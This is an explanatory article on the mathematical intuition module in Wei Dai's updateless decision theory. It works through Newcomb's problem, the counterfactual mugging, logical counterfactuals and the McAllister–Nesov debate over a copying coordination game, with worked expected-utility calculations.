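# The mathematical intuition module in updateless decision theory

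## Background: choosing the output of a program

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents that are computer programs, or that can treat themselves as if they were. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 on the discussion forum LessWrong, where much of the later work on it also appeared. Under UDT, as under most decision theories, an agent should take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent takes that option. Decision theorists disagree about what "its probability if the agent takes that option" means. In UDT, those probabilities come from a component that Dai named the mathematical intuition module ("the module" from here on). Dai specified what the module has to provide but left open how to build it.

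### The agent and its world programs

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) begins by putting the reader in the position of an AI's decision algorithm. You have your own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, which contains all your memories and sensory input. You must return another string, Y, as your decision. The question is what S should be, so you can't determine what to return just by running S.

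Dai then asks what follows if S, on input X, returns Y instead of some other string Z. A program is a mathematical object with a definite behaviour whether or not any machine runs it, and some programs contain S as a subroutine. If S returns Y on X, every program that calls S on X receives Y and continues with it. An agent that cares how some of those programs run can therefore get what it wants by choosing its output well.

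Updateless decision theory also represents the physical universe as a program. A world program is a program that represents a possible universe and contains the agent's computation. One example is a complete simulation of a universe in which, at some moment, a robot's processor runs S on data from the robot's cameras. An execution history is a full record of how a world program runs, from the first step onward, and the agent's utility function assigns values to these histories. An agent that wants a warm house assigns more value to histories in which the house is warm. Translating real human preferences into this form is a major unsolved problem, as Dai acknowledged, but it is separate from the module.

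The agent may not know which program its universe is, so Dai gives it a list of programs it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over combinations of their respective histories, E1, E2, E3 and so on. Often the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another. Its preferences then reduce to a weight for each program and a utility function for each program's history, and the weights function as prior probabilities.

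When X arrives, a conventional Bayesian agent would discard every possibility that conflicts with X and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Dai's agent keeps its list of world programs and their weights unchanged. This is usually harmless. Suppose a world program never calls S on X, and nothing in it depends on what S returns there. The program runs the same way whichever output the agent picks, so if the agent values each program separately, it adds the same amount to every option's score. Deleting it would not change the ranking of the options, and neither would rescaling the remaining weights, since multiplying every score by the same positive number keeps their order.

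One of Dai's examples shows the agent matching a Bayesian in this way. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The output with the best average score, over all the orders in which the balls might come out, is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. This is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian would get the same numbers by updating on each draw, but Dai's agent never revises a probability. For each input, such as "one red so far", it chooses the output that does best across the runs of the program.

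The two procedures give different results only when a world program conflicts with X and still depends on what S returns on X. This happens whenever something else in the world can predict the agent.

### Two problems about prediction

The older of the two standard examples is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In the problem, a being has an outstanding record of predicting people's choices, including yours. In front of you are a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. The being has already predicted your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

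Causal decision theory weighs outcomes by what the act would cause. Your choice can't change whether the million is in the box, and either way taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off, so you take both. Evidential decision theory weighs outcomes by their probability conditional on the act, and taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so you take one.

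People who favour taking one box point out that those who do so end up richer. Causal theorists answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports, that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that being rewarded for an act does not make it rational. They can grant that you would do well to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, and still hold that the act is a mistake. Specialists lean towards the causal side. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives 39% for two boxes and 31% for one among 1,071 philosophers, but 73% and 21% among the 48 of them who are decision theorists.

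A UDT agent takes one box. If the being makes its prediction by working out what S returns, the output of S determines both the prediction and the choice, so the histories in which S returns "one box" are the ones with a million dollars in the box.

UDT and evidential decision theory agree in Newcomb's problem but differ in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100.

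Paying now gets you nothing. Before the toss, though, being someone who pays had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses had an expected value of zero. Nesov stipulates that you hear of the game only after the toss, so you couldn't have signed a contract to bind yourself. You will never meet Omega again, so you have no reputation to protect. There is also no parallel branch of reality, or none worth caring about, in which another you collects the $10,000.

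Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay, because once they know the coin landed tails, paying neither causes a gain nor indicates one. LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory adds that both may commit to paying if they get the chance early enough. An evidential agent will commit at any time before it learns how the coin landed, provided it regards its choice as correlated with Omega's prediction. A causal agent will commit only before Omega has scanned it, since after that its commitment can no longer affect the prediction. Both may also pay on the spot if they think they might be the simulated copy inside Omega's prediction. Leaving that possibility aside, each theory endorses a commitment to pay and later recommends breaking it. UDT's supporters regard this as the defect to repair, and a UDT agent pays even after learning that the coin landed tails.

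Whether that counts in UDT's favour is a matter of judgement. Someone who knows the coin landed tails gives up $100 for the sake of an outcome that did not happen, and Nesov ended by asking whether this is really an example of winning. According to LessWrong's summary of the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on a closely related theory, argued that most people agree to pay once they picture Omega making such offers all the time.

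Dai wrote the story as a short program, with the sides of the coin swapped so that Omega asks for money on heads. The agent starts with $100. In the heads run, the program calls S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". In the tails run, the program calls a function named Omega_Predict on S and "heads" instead of asking the agent, and adds $10,000 if the function returns "give $100". Each run has weight one half.

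Suppose Omega_Predict always matches S. If S returns "give $100", the agent ends with nothing in the heads run and $10,100 in the tails run, an average of $5,050. If S returns anything else, the agent ends with $100 either way. The difference is Nesov's $4,950. An agent that excluded the tails run from its calculation after receiving the input "heads" would compare $0 with $100 and keep its money.

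### Programs that never call S

The case for paying depends entirely on the tails run, where Omega_Predict is the only link to the agent's choice. Dai does not show that function's code. It might simulate S line by line, in which case it contains a call to S, or it might reach its answer by a shortcut that contains no copy of S. The agent's choice ought to matter in both cases, so Dai distinguishes two kinds of consequence to cover them.

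The computational consequences of returning Y are those the agent can trace by finding where a program calls S on X, replacing the call with Y, and following the execution from there. The logical consequences also include effects on programs that never call S but contain another computation whose output is logically tied to that of S. In Dai's main example, this other computation is a subroutine S′ that has different code but always returns what S returns. The tie can also be partial, as when S′ returns only the first bit of what S returns or agrees with S on only some inputs.

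For example, one sorting routine might compare neighbouring items and swap them until the list is in order, while another splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. The routines share no code, and neither calls the other, but both return the same sorted list for every list of numbers. Anyone who learns what one returns therefore also learns what the other returns. If an agent were the first routine and cared about a program containing only the second, it would be wrong to conclude that its output had no bearing on that program.

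The agent can find calls to S by reading code, but recognising a logical tie can be arbitrarily hard, because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always return the same output. So the agent will often have to guess. In the mugging, it has to examine Omega_Predict and estimate how closely that function tracks the agent's own output, and it pays only if it judges the tracking close enough.

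### Uncertainty about settled facts

A guess of this kind differs from a guess about a coin because logic already settles the answer. Anyone who knows the definition of pi, for example, has all the information needed to work out its trillionth decimal digit. But a person who cannot compute the digit or look it up would be sensible to give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one in ten and to bet accordingly. This uncertainty, which comes from not having done the computation, is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on how to assign such probabilities, gives mathematical conjectures and the behaviour of long-running programs as typical cases.

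Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about a digit of pi that the reasoner hasn't computed. When a coin is in the air, heads and tails are both consistent with everything the reasoner knows. But nine of the ten candidate digits contradict the definition of pi, and the reasoner can't tell which nine. The standard rules give every logical truth probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, so a reasoner who obeyed them perfectly would have to know the digit before computing anything. *Logical Induction* traces the observation that coherent probabilities require logical omniscience back at least to Good in 1950.

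Dai called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem and assumed that the agent has access to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow lets it form beliefs about the likely consequences of its choices. For each candidate output, this module supplies a probability for every way the world programs might run if S returned that output, and the agent returns the candidate with the highest expected utility. The word "intuition" fits because mathematicians hold confident opinions about unproved conjectures, and the module would similarly assign probabilities to unproved claims about programs.

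But the module has to do more than guess digits of pi well. A guess about a digit has a right answer, and more computation improves the guess. The agent wants to know what would happen if S returned Y and what would happen if S returned Z. S is a deterministic program, so its output on X is as fixed as any digit of pi. If S in fact returns Y, then "S returns Z on X" is false in the same way as "seven is even", and it holds in no possible course of events.

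The difficulty gets worse when the agent knows more about itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), a survey of the obstacles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that an agent able to work out its own action gives every alternative probability zero. The probability of a result B given an action A is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which is 0/0 for any action the agent knows it will not take. The analysis of "if it were so" conditionals that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker brought to decision theory does not make the alternatives comparable either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this analysis counts such a conditional as true if its second half holds in the nearest possible world where its first half holds, or if there is no such world. So if there is no possible world where S returns Z, "if S returned Z, the agent would gain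 a million dollars" and "if S returned Z, the agent would lose everything" are both true.

An agent with limited computing power avoids the division by zero as long as it hasn't worked out what it will do. It still has to assign definite and sensible consequences to every output on its list, even though all but one of those outputs are mathematically impossible.

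## What the module takes in and gives out

Dai described the module in a few lines of prose. Tyrrell McAllister's 2011 note, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restated it as a mathematical function. The note specifies exactly what the function takes in and what it must give out, but gives no method for computing it.

### A probability for every way the programs might run

McAllister keeps Dai's list of world programs and adds a set of inputs the agent might receive and a set of outputs it might return. Each world program comes with a set of execution histories that are possible as far as the agent or its designers know. A deterministic program has only one actual history, and the others are in the set because nobody has ruled them out yet.

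Choosing one history for each program gives a sequence E = (E1, E2, E3, ...), and the agent's utility function assigns this sequence a value, U(E).

The module is a function M that takes an input X, an output Y and a sequence E. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that P1 would run as E1, P2 as E2 and so on, if the agent returned Y on receiving X. McAllister requires that these values are never negative and that, for each X and Y, they add up to 1 over all sequences E.

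When X arrives, the agent works out a score for each output Y:

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over every sequence E

The agent then returns the output with the highest score. If there are two possible outputs, the module must supply two complete distributions over the same set of sequences. One of them describes the results of an output that the agent will not return, but it matters as much as the other because the agent decides by comparing their scores. A logical counterfactual, which philosophers call a counterpossible, is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation returned something other than what it does return.

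The formula assumes that weighting utilities by probabilities is the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Dai called this a placeholder in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and in the comments he said he had little idea whether maximising expected utility makes sense for this kind of uncertainty.

McAllister also leaves open how much of the world programs' source code the module receives. He believes that Dai generally gives it the complete code, but the formula only requires enough knowledge to assign probabilities to histories. An agent with only part of a program's code can therefore still use the formula, but its module must then handle uncertainty about both the missing code and the consequences of the code it has. Alternatively, the agent can treat every possible completion of the code as a separate world program with its own weight, so that the module only has to answer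 mathematical questions.

### Choosing a whole policy

In 2010 Dai found a coordination problem that his original theory, now called UDT1, seemed unable to solve. In his revised theory, UDT1.1, the agent instead chooses a policy, which maps every input it might receive to an output.

The module for UDT1.1 has two arguments. M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E if the agent implemented policy f, and the score of a policy is

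EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every sequence E

The agent can do this calculation before it receives any input. Once it has found the best policy, it answers each input by looking up the corresponding output. It never has to calculate an expected utility again as long as it remembers the policy.

An agent with a fixed mapping can act many times and respond to the results of its earlier acts, because the input includes all of its memories. The same question on Monday and on Tuesday therefore counts as two inputs, and a policy can map them to different answers.

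A UDT1 module that evaluates output Y on input X also has to estimate what the agent returns on other inputs, since the world programs may call the agent on those too. A module that evaluates policies does not need to estimate this, because a policy specifies the agent's output for every input.

But the agent then has many more options to evaluate. With n inputs and k outputs there are k^n policies, because each input can go with any of the k outputs. With two outputs, two inputs give four policies and ten inputs give 1,024. There are 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs, so even with only two outputs the number of policies has more than 315,000 digits. McAllister's agent only has to consider the policies it can't rule out implementing, but an agent that knows little about its own behaviour can't rule out many.

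The agent's code implements exactly one policy. For every other policy f, M(f, E) is the probability that E would occur if the code computed f, which it does not. An agent with two inputs and two outputs has four possible policies, so the module has to evaluate three that the code does not implement. UDT1.1 changes the form of the logical counterfactuals that the module has to evaluate but still provides no method for evaluating them.

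### The counterfactual mugging in numbers

Dai's program for the counterfactual mugging is small enough that M can be written out in full. In his version, Omega asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands heads, and pays the agent $10,000 on tails if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads.

We can treat the heads run and the tails run as two world programs. The heads run ends with a balance of $0 or $100 and the tails run with $10,100 or $100, so there are four possible sequences E. The utility of a sequence is the average of its two balances. Only the input "heads" matters, so choosing a policy means choosing an output for that input, and the problem is the same for UDT1 and UDT1.1.

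Let p1 be the module's probability that Omega predicts payment if the agent pays, and p2 its probability that Omega predicts payment if the agent refuses.

| Heads run ends with | Tails run ends with | Utility | M if the agent pays | M if the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,100 | 5,050 | p1 | 0 |
| $0 | $100 | 50 | 1 − p1 | 0 |
| $100 | $10,100 | 5,100 | 0 | p2 |
| $100 | $100 | 100 | 0 | 1 − p2 |

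The zeros follow from the text of the program, which deducts $100 in the heads run exactly when S returns "give $100". The scores are then

paying: 5,050 × p1 + 50 × (1 − p1) = 50 + 5,000 × p1

refusing: 5,100 × p2 + 100 × (1 − p2) = 100 + 5,000 × p2

The agent pays exactly when p1 exceeds p2 by more than 0.01. That threshold is the $100 payment divided by the $10,000 prize.

If Omega is infallible, p1 = 1 and p2 = 0, and the scores are 5,050 for paying and 100 for refusing. If the module assigns Omega an accuracy of 51% whichever way the agent decides, then p1 = 0.51 and p2 = 0.49, and paying still scores higher, with 2,600 against 2,550. The break-even accuracy is 50.5%.

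If p1 and p2 are equal, refusing is worth $50 more than paying, whatever their common value. An agent should therefore keep its money if it is certain that Omega will predict payment whatever the agent does, or certain that Omega never will.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Here p1 is the probability that the opaque box contains the million given one-boxing, and p2 is the probability given two-boxing. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × p1 and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000 × p2, so one-boxing is better when p1 exceeds p2 by more than 0.001. A causal decision theorist can accept this arithmetic and still take both boxes, on the grounds that the box's contents don't depend on the choice, so p1 equals p2.

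All the disagreement in these problems is therefore about the two numbers. Omega's track record can't supply both of them directly, because it consists of cases in which Omega predicted what an agent actually did. The module also needs the probability that Omega would have made a given prediction if this agent, on this input, had returned an output that its code does not return.

### The work behind the two numbers

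The module has to find the agent's computation inside the world program before it can arrive at p1 and p2. This is easy in Dai's examples because the program calls the agent by name. A program for a physical universe would specify how matter behaves, and the agent's computation would be an unlabeled pattern in the activity of some processor.

A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggested a set-up that avoids this search. The world program contains calls to an opaque "oracle" that always returns the agent's future output. For each option, the agent substitutes that option for the oracle's answer and simulates the world. It then picks the option with the best result. This procedure takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Because the agent never looks inside the oracle, it also avoids an infinite regress in which it simulates a world that simulates the agent simulating the world.

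Dai doubted that this would help an agent outside a tournament. The commenter had cited Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of program equivalence to every non-trivial property of a program's input–output behaviour. Dai replied that an AI has to judge such properties anyway, using methods that are sometimes wrong. He also asked how an AI that met Omega in real life would know to represent it as an oracle call. Marking the oracle calls in the world program by hand does a large part of the module's job in advance.

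The module also has to estimate which other parts of the program vary with the agent's output. In the mugging, the only candidate is Omega_Predict, and the difference between p1 and p2 comes entirely from that estimate. In a larger world, the candidates could include any computation that resembles the agent's own or reasons about it.

The module also has to finish in time. For simplicity, Dai presented the calculation as a brute-force search, but he expected a real agent to use something cleverer. The sum runs over every sequence of histories, and a world program that never halts has an infinite history, which the agent can handle only through a finite description. Histories can also depend on hard mathematics unrelated to the agent, as they would if Omega used a distant digit of pi instead of a coin.

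An agent could not avoid these limits by simulating everything outside itself in perfect detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2009 discussion with Dai that the transistors in an agent's computer exert a slight gravitational pull on their surroundings. The transistors' states depend on a computation that the agent has not finished, so it can't finish simulating its surroundings without first finishing a simulation of itself.

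### Priors and theorem provers

The agent's prior is separate from M, though the two are easy to confuse because M returns probabilities about worlds. The prior consists of the weights on the world programs. These weights are part of the utility function, and in the mugging they are the two factors of 1/2 in the average. M doesn't contain the probability that the coin landed heads, since every sequence E includes one history for the heads run and another for the tails run.

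The two components work separately, so changing the weights can change the decision even when the module's estimates about Omega stay the same. Suppose the agent gives the tails run a weight of only 0.01 and the heads run 0.99. Paying then costs 0.99 × $100 = $99 and gains 0.01 × $10,000 × (p1 − p2), so the agent pays only if p1 exceeds p2 by more than 0.99.

A theorem prover is a program that searches for derivations of a statement from a set of axioms. It may find a proof, find a refutation or run forever, whereas M has to return a number for every output and every sequence. False premises also cause a problem, because adding "S returns Z" to a full description of S makes the axioms contradictory when S in fact returns Y. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover can derive both that the tails run ends with $10,100 and that it ends with $100. An agent that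 gave probability 1 to both would break McAllister's condition that the probabilities add up to 1. M therefore has to draw only some of the conclusions that classical logic allows from an impossible premise.

### Replacing the agent with a constant

A simulator can do this by replacing each call to S with the output under consideration and tracing only the computational consequences. This creates no contradiction, because the modified program no longer contains the code that would have returned a different output.

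Dai appealed to this procedure in the 2009 discussion, in reply to a puzzle from Gary Drescher. In the puzzle, an agent can take any of the actions A1 to An, and it knows that each action Ai is worth exactly i. While considering A6, it reasons that it always maximises utility and that A7 is worth 7, so if it chose A6, A6 would have to be worth at least 7. An agent that trusted this inference would have no reason to prefer A7.

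Dai wrote a world program that calls S and passes the answer to a function, ActionToValue, which turns Ai into i. To evaluate A6, the agent replaces S with "return A6", runs the program and gets 6. It does the same for the other actions and returns An. Dai said that S is not programmed to make Drescher's inference. He then qualified this by saying that his reply assumed the "mathematical intuition" black box does this substitution.

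The qualification is important because substitution gives different answers in the mugging depending on how Omega's code is written. If Omega_Predict calls S by name, the simulator replaces that call too, so p1 is 1, p2 is 0, and the agent pays. If Omega_Predict reaches the same prediction without calling S, the simulator has no call to replace. The output it writes into the heads run then has no effect on the tails run, so p1 equals p2 and the agent refuses, however accurate Omega is. A module that only substitutes therefore misses the logical consequences that Dai wanted UDT to cover.

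Yudkowsky objected on similar grounds that the agent has to know that its output bears on whether a box contains a million dollars. He proposed dividing the module into two parts. The first would invent a causal graph, a step he conceded was "still magic". The second would work out what changes in the graph when the output is Y, using rules the computer scientist Judea Pearl had supplied.

Dai later gave a different answer to Drescher's puzzle. He wrote that the agent should assume, while predicting the consequences of A6, that A6 has the higher expected utility. It should predict that a very similar agent about to make the same decision will also choose A6. After making the prediction, the agent drops the assumption, and a separate routine assigns utilities to the predicted histories. Dai did not see how Drescher's inference could cause trouble in this procedure.

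The separation stops the assumption from altering U, but it doesn't determine which histories the module predicts. The statements that S maximises utility, that ActionToValue gives 6 for A6 and 7 for A7, and that S returns A6 can't all be true. If the module drops the first, it predicts a history in which the agent gets 6. If it drops the second, it could predict a history in which A6 yields 7 or more, and the utility routine would then score that history as written and reproduce the mistake. The module needs a rule for which statements to keep when it supposes an output, and Dai's second answer doesn't provide one.

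### Supposing an output and learning of it

Ordinary conditional probability has a rule of this kind, but it is for working out what to believe after learning a fact, not what would happen if the fact were true. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with John F. Kennedy's assassination. If a reliable source tells you that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, you conclude that someone else did. If you ask what would have happened had Oswald not shot him, the usual answer is that nobody would have. Similarly, if you chose A6, forgot, and then learned of your choice from someone trustworthy, you would reasonably conclude that you had found A6 to be the best option, but that conclusion is no basis for deciding whether to choose A6.

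The two also differ in form. Conditional probabilities all come from a single distribution over both the agent's action and everything else, so they constrain one another. If p1 and p2 were conditional probabilities, the overall probability that Omega predicts payment would have to equal p1 times the probability that the agent pays plus p2 times the probability that it refuses. McAllister's M contains no probability that the agent pays. It has a separate distribution for each output, and each distribution must add up to 1. This holds even for an output that the agent is certain it will not return, for which the conditional probability is undefined.

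The same gap exists in functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. Its agents ask what would happen if the theory itself recommended a given act. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which you can see the million dollars in the box. Because you can see the money, the probability that it is there is practically 1, whatever you do. But if the theory recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left that box empty, so you would probably end up with $1,000. The supposition has to override what you can see, and Yudkowsky and Soares state that it is counterpossible. Schwarz observes that spelling out the theory would require specifying how to compute the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition.

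## Examples that assume the module's answers

A typical worked example in UDT describes a problem, states how the world would run for each output, and calculates which output scores highest. Nobody has specified how the module computes its probabilities, so the person writing the example has to supply them. In June 2010 McAllister and Nesov argued about whether such an example can show that UDT handles a problem correctly. They were discussing the coordination game that had led Dai to replace UDT1 with UDT1.1 that February.

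### Two copies that must choose differently

In Dai's game, Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and has to choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

The world program calls S twice, once on the input "1" and once on the input "2". Its four possible execution histories, labeled by the two outputs in order, are AA, AB, BA and BB. The two copies of S have the same code and the same preferences, valuing AB and BA at 20, and AA and BB at zero.

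A UDT1 agent that receives "1" has to estimate what S would return on "2" if S returned A on "1". Dai considered both possible answers. In the first, S(1) = A implies S(2) = A, and by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. The copies then make the same choice either way and get nothing.

Now suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B, so that by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both outputs then score 20, and copy 1 might as well return A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so the copies again get nothing. Dai concluded that neither implication can be right.

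A UDT1.1 agent wins this game. It lists the four policies, finds that AB and BA both score 20, and breaks the tie by taking whichever comes earlier in its list, say AB. Copy 1 looks up its own number in that policy and returns A. Copy 2 goes through the same list, picks the same policy and returns B. A shared tie-breaking rule loses under UDT1 because the copies use it to choose an output instead of a policy, so both return the same letter.

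A UDT1 agent could also win with a tie-breaking rule that picks A on input "1" and B on input "2", but then the programmer who wrote the rule would already have solved the game. When commenters explained how they would play, Dai replied that the game was not hard. He wanted to know whether an agent could find the right answer from logical correlations alone, and how to design an algorithm that would solve this and every other problem it might face.

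### The symmetry between the copies

Nesov and Dai discussed the game again in the comments on McAllister's *UDT agents as deontologists* (2010). In that post, McAllister proposed viewing a UDT agent as caring only about whether its act maximises a fixed function its builders gave it. One reader objected that any possible agent fits this description.

Nesov thought Dai was wrong to appeal to symmetry. S is deterministic, so one of the statements S(1) = A and S(1) = B is false, and a false statement implies anything. You therefore can't infer the consequences of one from the consequences of the other. The agent has only probabilities for such implications, and Nesov saw no reason for these to be symmetric.

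Dai replied that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and he could find nothing in UDT1 that did. Nesov answered that the inputs, "1" and "2", are different. The module's probabilities depend on what it can prove with limited resources, which can vary with details of its implementation. The asymmetry could therefore be inside the module rather than in the explicit part of UDT.

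Dai's result holds even without symmetry between A and B. Let a be the probability that the other copy also returns A if this one returns A, and let b be the probability that the other copy also returns B if this one returns B. If the module gives both copies the same a and b, each copy calculates

returning A: 20 × (1 − a)

returning B: 20 × (1 − b)

Both copies compare the same two numbers, so they return the same output and get nothing, whatever a and b are. This argument assumes only that the module gives the same estimates on both inputs and that the tie-breaking rule ignores the input. A UDT1 agent with such a rule therefore needs a module that distinguishes copy 1 from copy 2.

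### A module written to win

McAllister wrote down a module of this kind. For each input and output, it gives probability 1 to a single history:

| Input | Output | History with probability 1 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | AB | 20 |
| 1 | B | BB | 0 |
| 2 | A | AA | 0 |
| 2 | B | AB | 20 |

Copy 1 compares 20 with 0 and returns A. Copy 2 compares 0 with 20 and returns B. The history is AB, and the copies get $20 between them. McAllister concluded that UDT1 could win the game without choosing whole policies.

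He added that the table made sense. If someone interfered with copy 1 and made it return B while copy 2 carried on as before, the history would be BB, as the table shows.

One version of his comment listed BB instead of AA as the outcome when copy 2 returns A, which is impossible because copy 2 returns B in BB. An agent with this faulty table still wins, since AA and BB are both worth nothing, so winning is not even a sign that the module has analyzed the world program correctly.

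Nesov called the example cheating because, in his view, McAllister had chosen the winning outputs first and then written a module to produce them. McAllister replied that Dai had not explained where the module's probabilities come from either, and that he was only proving that a winning UDT1 agent exists. Nesov objected that leaving a component unexplained is different from filling it with arbitrary contents, and that someone free to choose the contents can make the agent do anything, including the worst thing available.

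### A module for any output

Nesov's claim has a two-line proof. Take any input X and any output Y*, and choose two sequences of histories, E⁺ and E⁻, with U(E⁺) greater than U(E⁻).

1. Set M(X, Y*, E⁺) = 1, set M(X, Y, E⁻) = 1 for every other output Y, and set all other values of M on input X to zero.
2. Then EU(Y*) = U(E⁺) > U(E⁻) = EU(Y) for every other output Y, so the agent returns Y*.

This module satisfies McAllister's formal definition because its values are never negative and add up to 1 for each output. The proof assumes only that the agent prefers some sequences to others. It also works for UDT1.1, with policies in place of outputs.

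In the discussion, McAllister added that a module has to give probability zero to any history that contradicts the output under consideration, so M(1, B, AA) must be zero. This requirement is enough to settle some problems. If a world program does nothing except pay $5 for A and $10 for B, only one history fits each output, and the agent has to return B.

The standard constrains the module much less when part of the history depends on something other than the output. In the copying game, a module can predict that the other copy will return B whatever this copy does. Each copy then expects 20 from A and 0 from B, so both return A and get nothing. In Newcomb's problem, a module can predict that the million is in the box if the agent takes both boxes and missing if it takes one. The agent then takes both boxes, expecting $1,001,000, but gets $1,000 if the predictor is reliable.

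A UDT agent takes one box with one module and two boxes with another, so its one-boxing with a particular module is not evidence for UDT. UDT favours one-boxing only if there is a reason to use a module that ties the prediction to the output.

The choice of problem can similarly determine the answer. *UDT1.01*, the first post in a later series on turning UDT into a workable algorithm, notes that for any policy, one can invent an environment where only that policy gets a good outcome and all others get a terrible one. Even with a correct module, a writer can choose an example after the fact to favour whichever policy they prefer.

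### Three conditions

McAllister then tried to derive a winning module from requirements that don't mention winning. There are two inputs, two outputs and four histories, so he had sixteen values of M to fill in. Half of them must be zero because the history contradicts the output:

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, output A | ? | ? | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1, output B | 0 | 0 | ? | ? |
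| Input 2, output A | ? | 0 | ? | 0 |
| Input 2, output B | 0 | ? | 0 | ? |

He proposed three conditions on the remaining values:

- Certainty: for each input and output, the module gives probability 1 to a single history.
- Accuracy: the agent gets the utility that it expects from the output it returns.
- Counterfactual accuracy: take the outputs that the agent really returns on every input, and suppose that someone interferes with its run so that it returns something else on one input. The module must give probability 1 to the history that would result.

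Because each copy's module is certain about what the other copy returns, each row has only two possibilities, A or B. For each possible prediction for copy 1, McAllister worked out what copy 1 would return and filled in the rows for copy 2 to match. Where copy 1's outputs tied, he tried both ways of breaking the tie.

| Prediction for copy 2 if copy 1 returns A | Prediction for copy 2 if copy 1 returns B | Copy 1 returns | Copy 2 returns | Verdict |
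|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | A | B | meets all three conditions |
| B | A | A, by tie-break | B | fails counterfactual accuracy |
| B | A | B, by tie-break | A | fails counterfactual accuracy |
| A | B | A, by tie-break | B | fails accuracy |
| A | B | B, by tie-break | A | fails accuracy |
| A | A | B | A | meets all three conditions |

Suppose a module predicts that copy 2 will always do the opposite of copy 1. Copy 1 expects 20 from either output, and its tie-breaking rule picks A. Copy 2's rows then correctly list AA as the result of returning A and AB as the result of returning B, so copy 2 returns B. The module had predicted BA if copy 1 returned B. But if someone forced copy 1 to return B, copy 2 would still return B and the history would be BB, so the module's prediction violates counterfactual accuracy.

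Another module predicts that copy 2 will always return the same output as copy 1, so copy 1 expects $0 from either output. But whichever one it returns, copy 2 returns the other and the copies get $20, so the module is inaccurate.

Only two modules meet all three conditions. One is McAllister's original table, which produces AB, and the other is its mirror image, which produces BA. Both win, which McAllister took as an answer to Nesov because none of the conditions assumes anything about which outputs are best.

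But the copies get $20 in all six rows, including the four that McAllister rejected. Copy 2's half of the table is always right about what copy 1 returns, so copy 2 can win the game by returning the opposite. The rejected rows start from the implications that Dai had considered, which led to a loss in his argument because copy 2 used the same estimates as copy 1.

### A game in which the conditions are not enough

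Both surviving modules give the same prediction for the other copy whichever output this copy returns, so they contain no logical correlation between the copies. This follows from counterfactual accuracy, which changes the output on one input and holds the output on the other fixed.

The conditions describe a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices where no player can do better by switching alone. Suppose the copies return y1 and y2. By accuracy, copy 1's score for y1 is the utility it actually gets. By counterfactual accuracy, its score for the alternative is the utility it would get if it switched while copy 2 still returned y2. Copy 1 therefore returns y1 only if switching alone would not give it more utility, and the same applies to copy 2.

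In Dai's game, the two equilibria, AB and BA, are also the two best outcomes, which is unusual. *UDT1.01* points out that players who share a utility function can still be in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another combination of choices. The post compares a UDT1 agent to a player who acts as if its choice were independent of everyone else's, when it could join its alternate selves in the best overall policy.

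A new game, which is not part of the 2010 exchange, shows what this means for McAllister's conditions. Two copies again receive the inputs "1" and "2". The utility is 20 if both return A, 10 if both return B, and zero if they differ. Suppose that the module predicts that the other copy will return B whatever this copy does:

| Input | Output | History with probability 1 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
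| 1 | A | AB | 0 |
| 1 | B | BB | 10 |
| 2 | A | BA | 0 |
| 2 | B | BB | 10 |

Both copies return B and earn 10. The module is certain about every history. It is accurate, because each copy expects 10 and gets 10. It is also counterfactually accurate, because forcing either copy alone to return A would produce a mismatch, which earns 0, as the table predicts. All three conditions therefore hold. They also hold for a module that predicts A in every case, and with that module the agent earns 20, so the conditions don't determine which outcome the agent gets.

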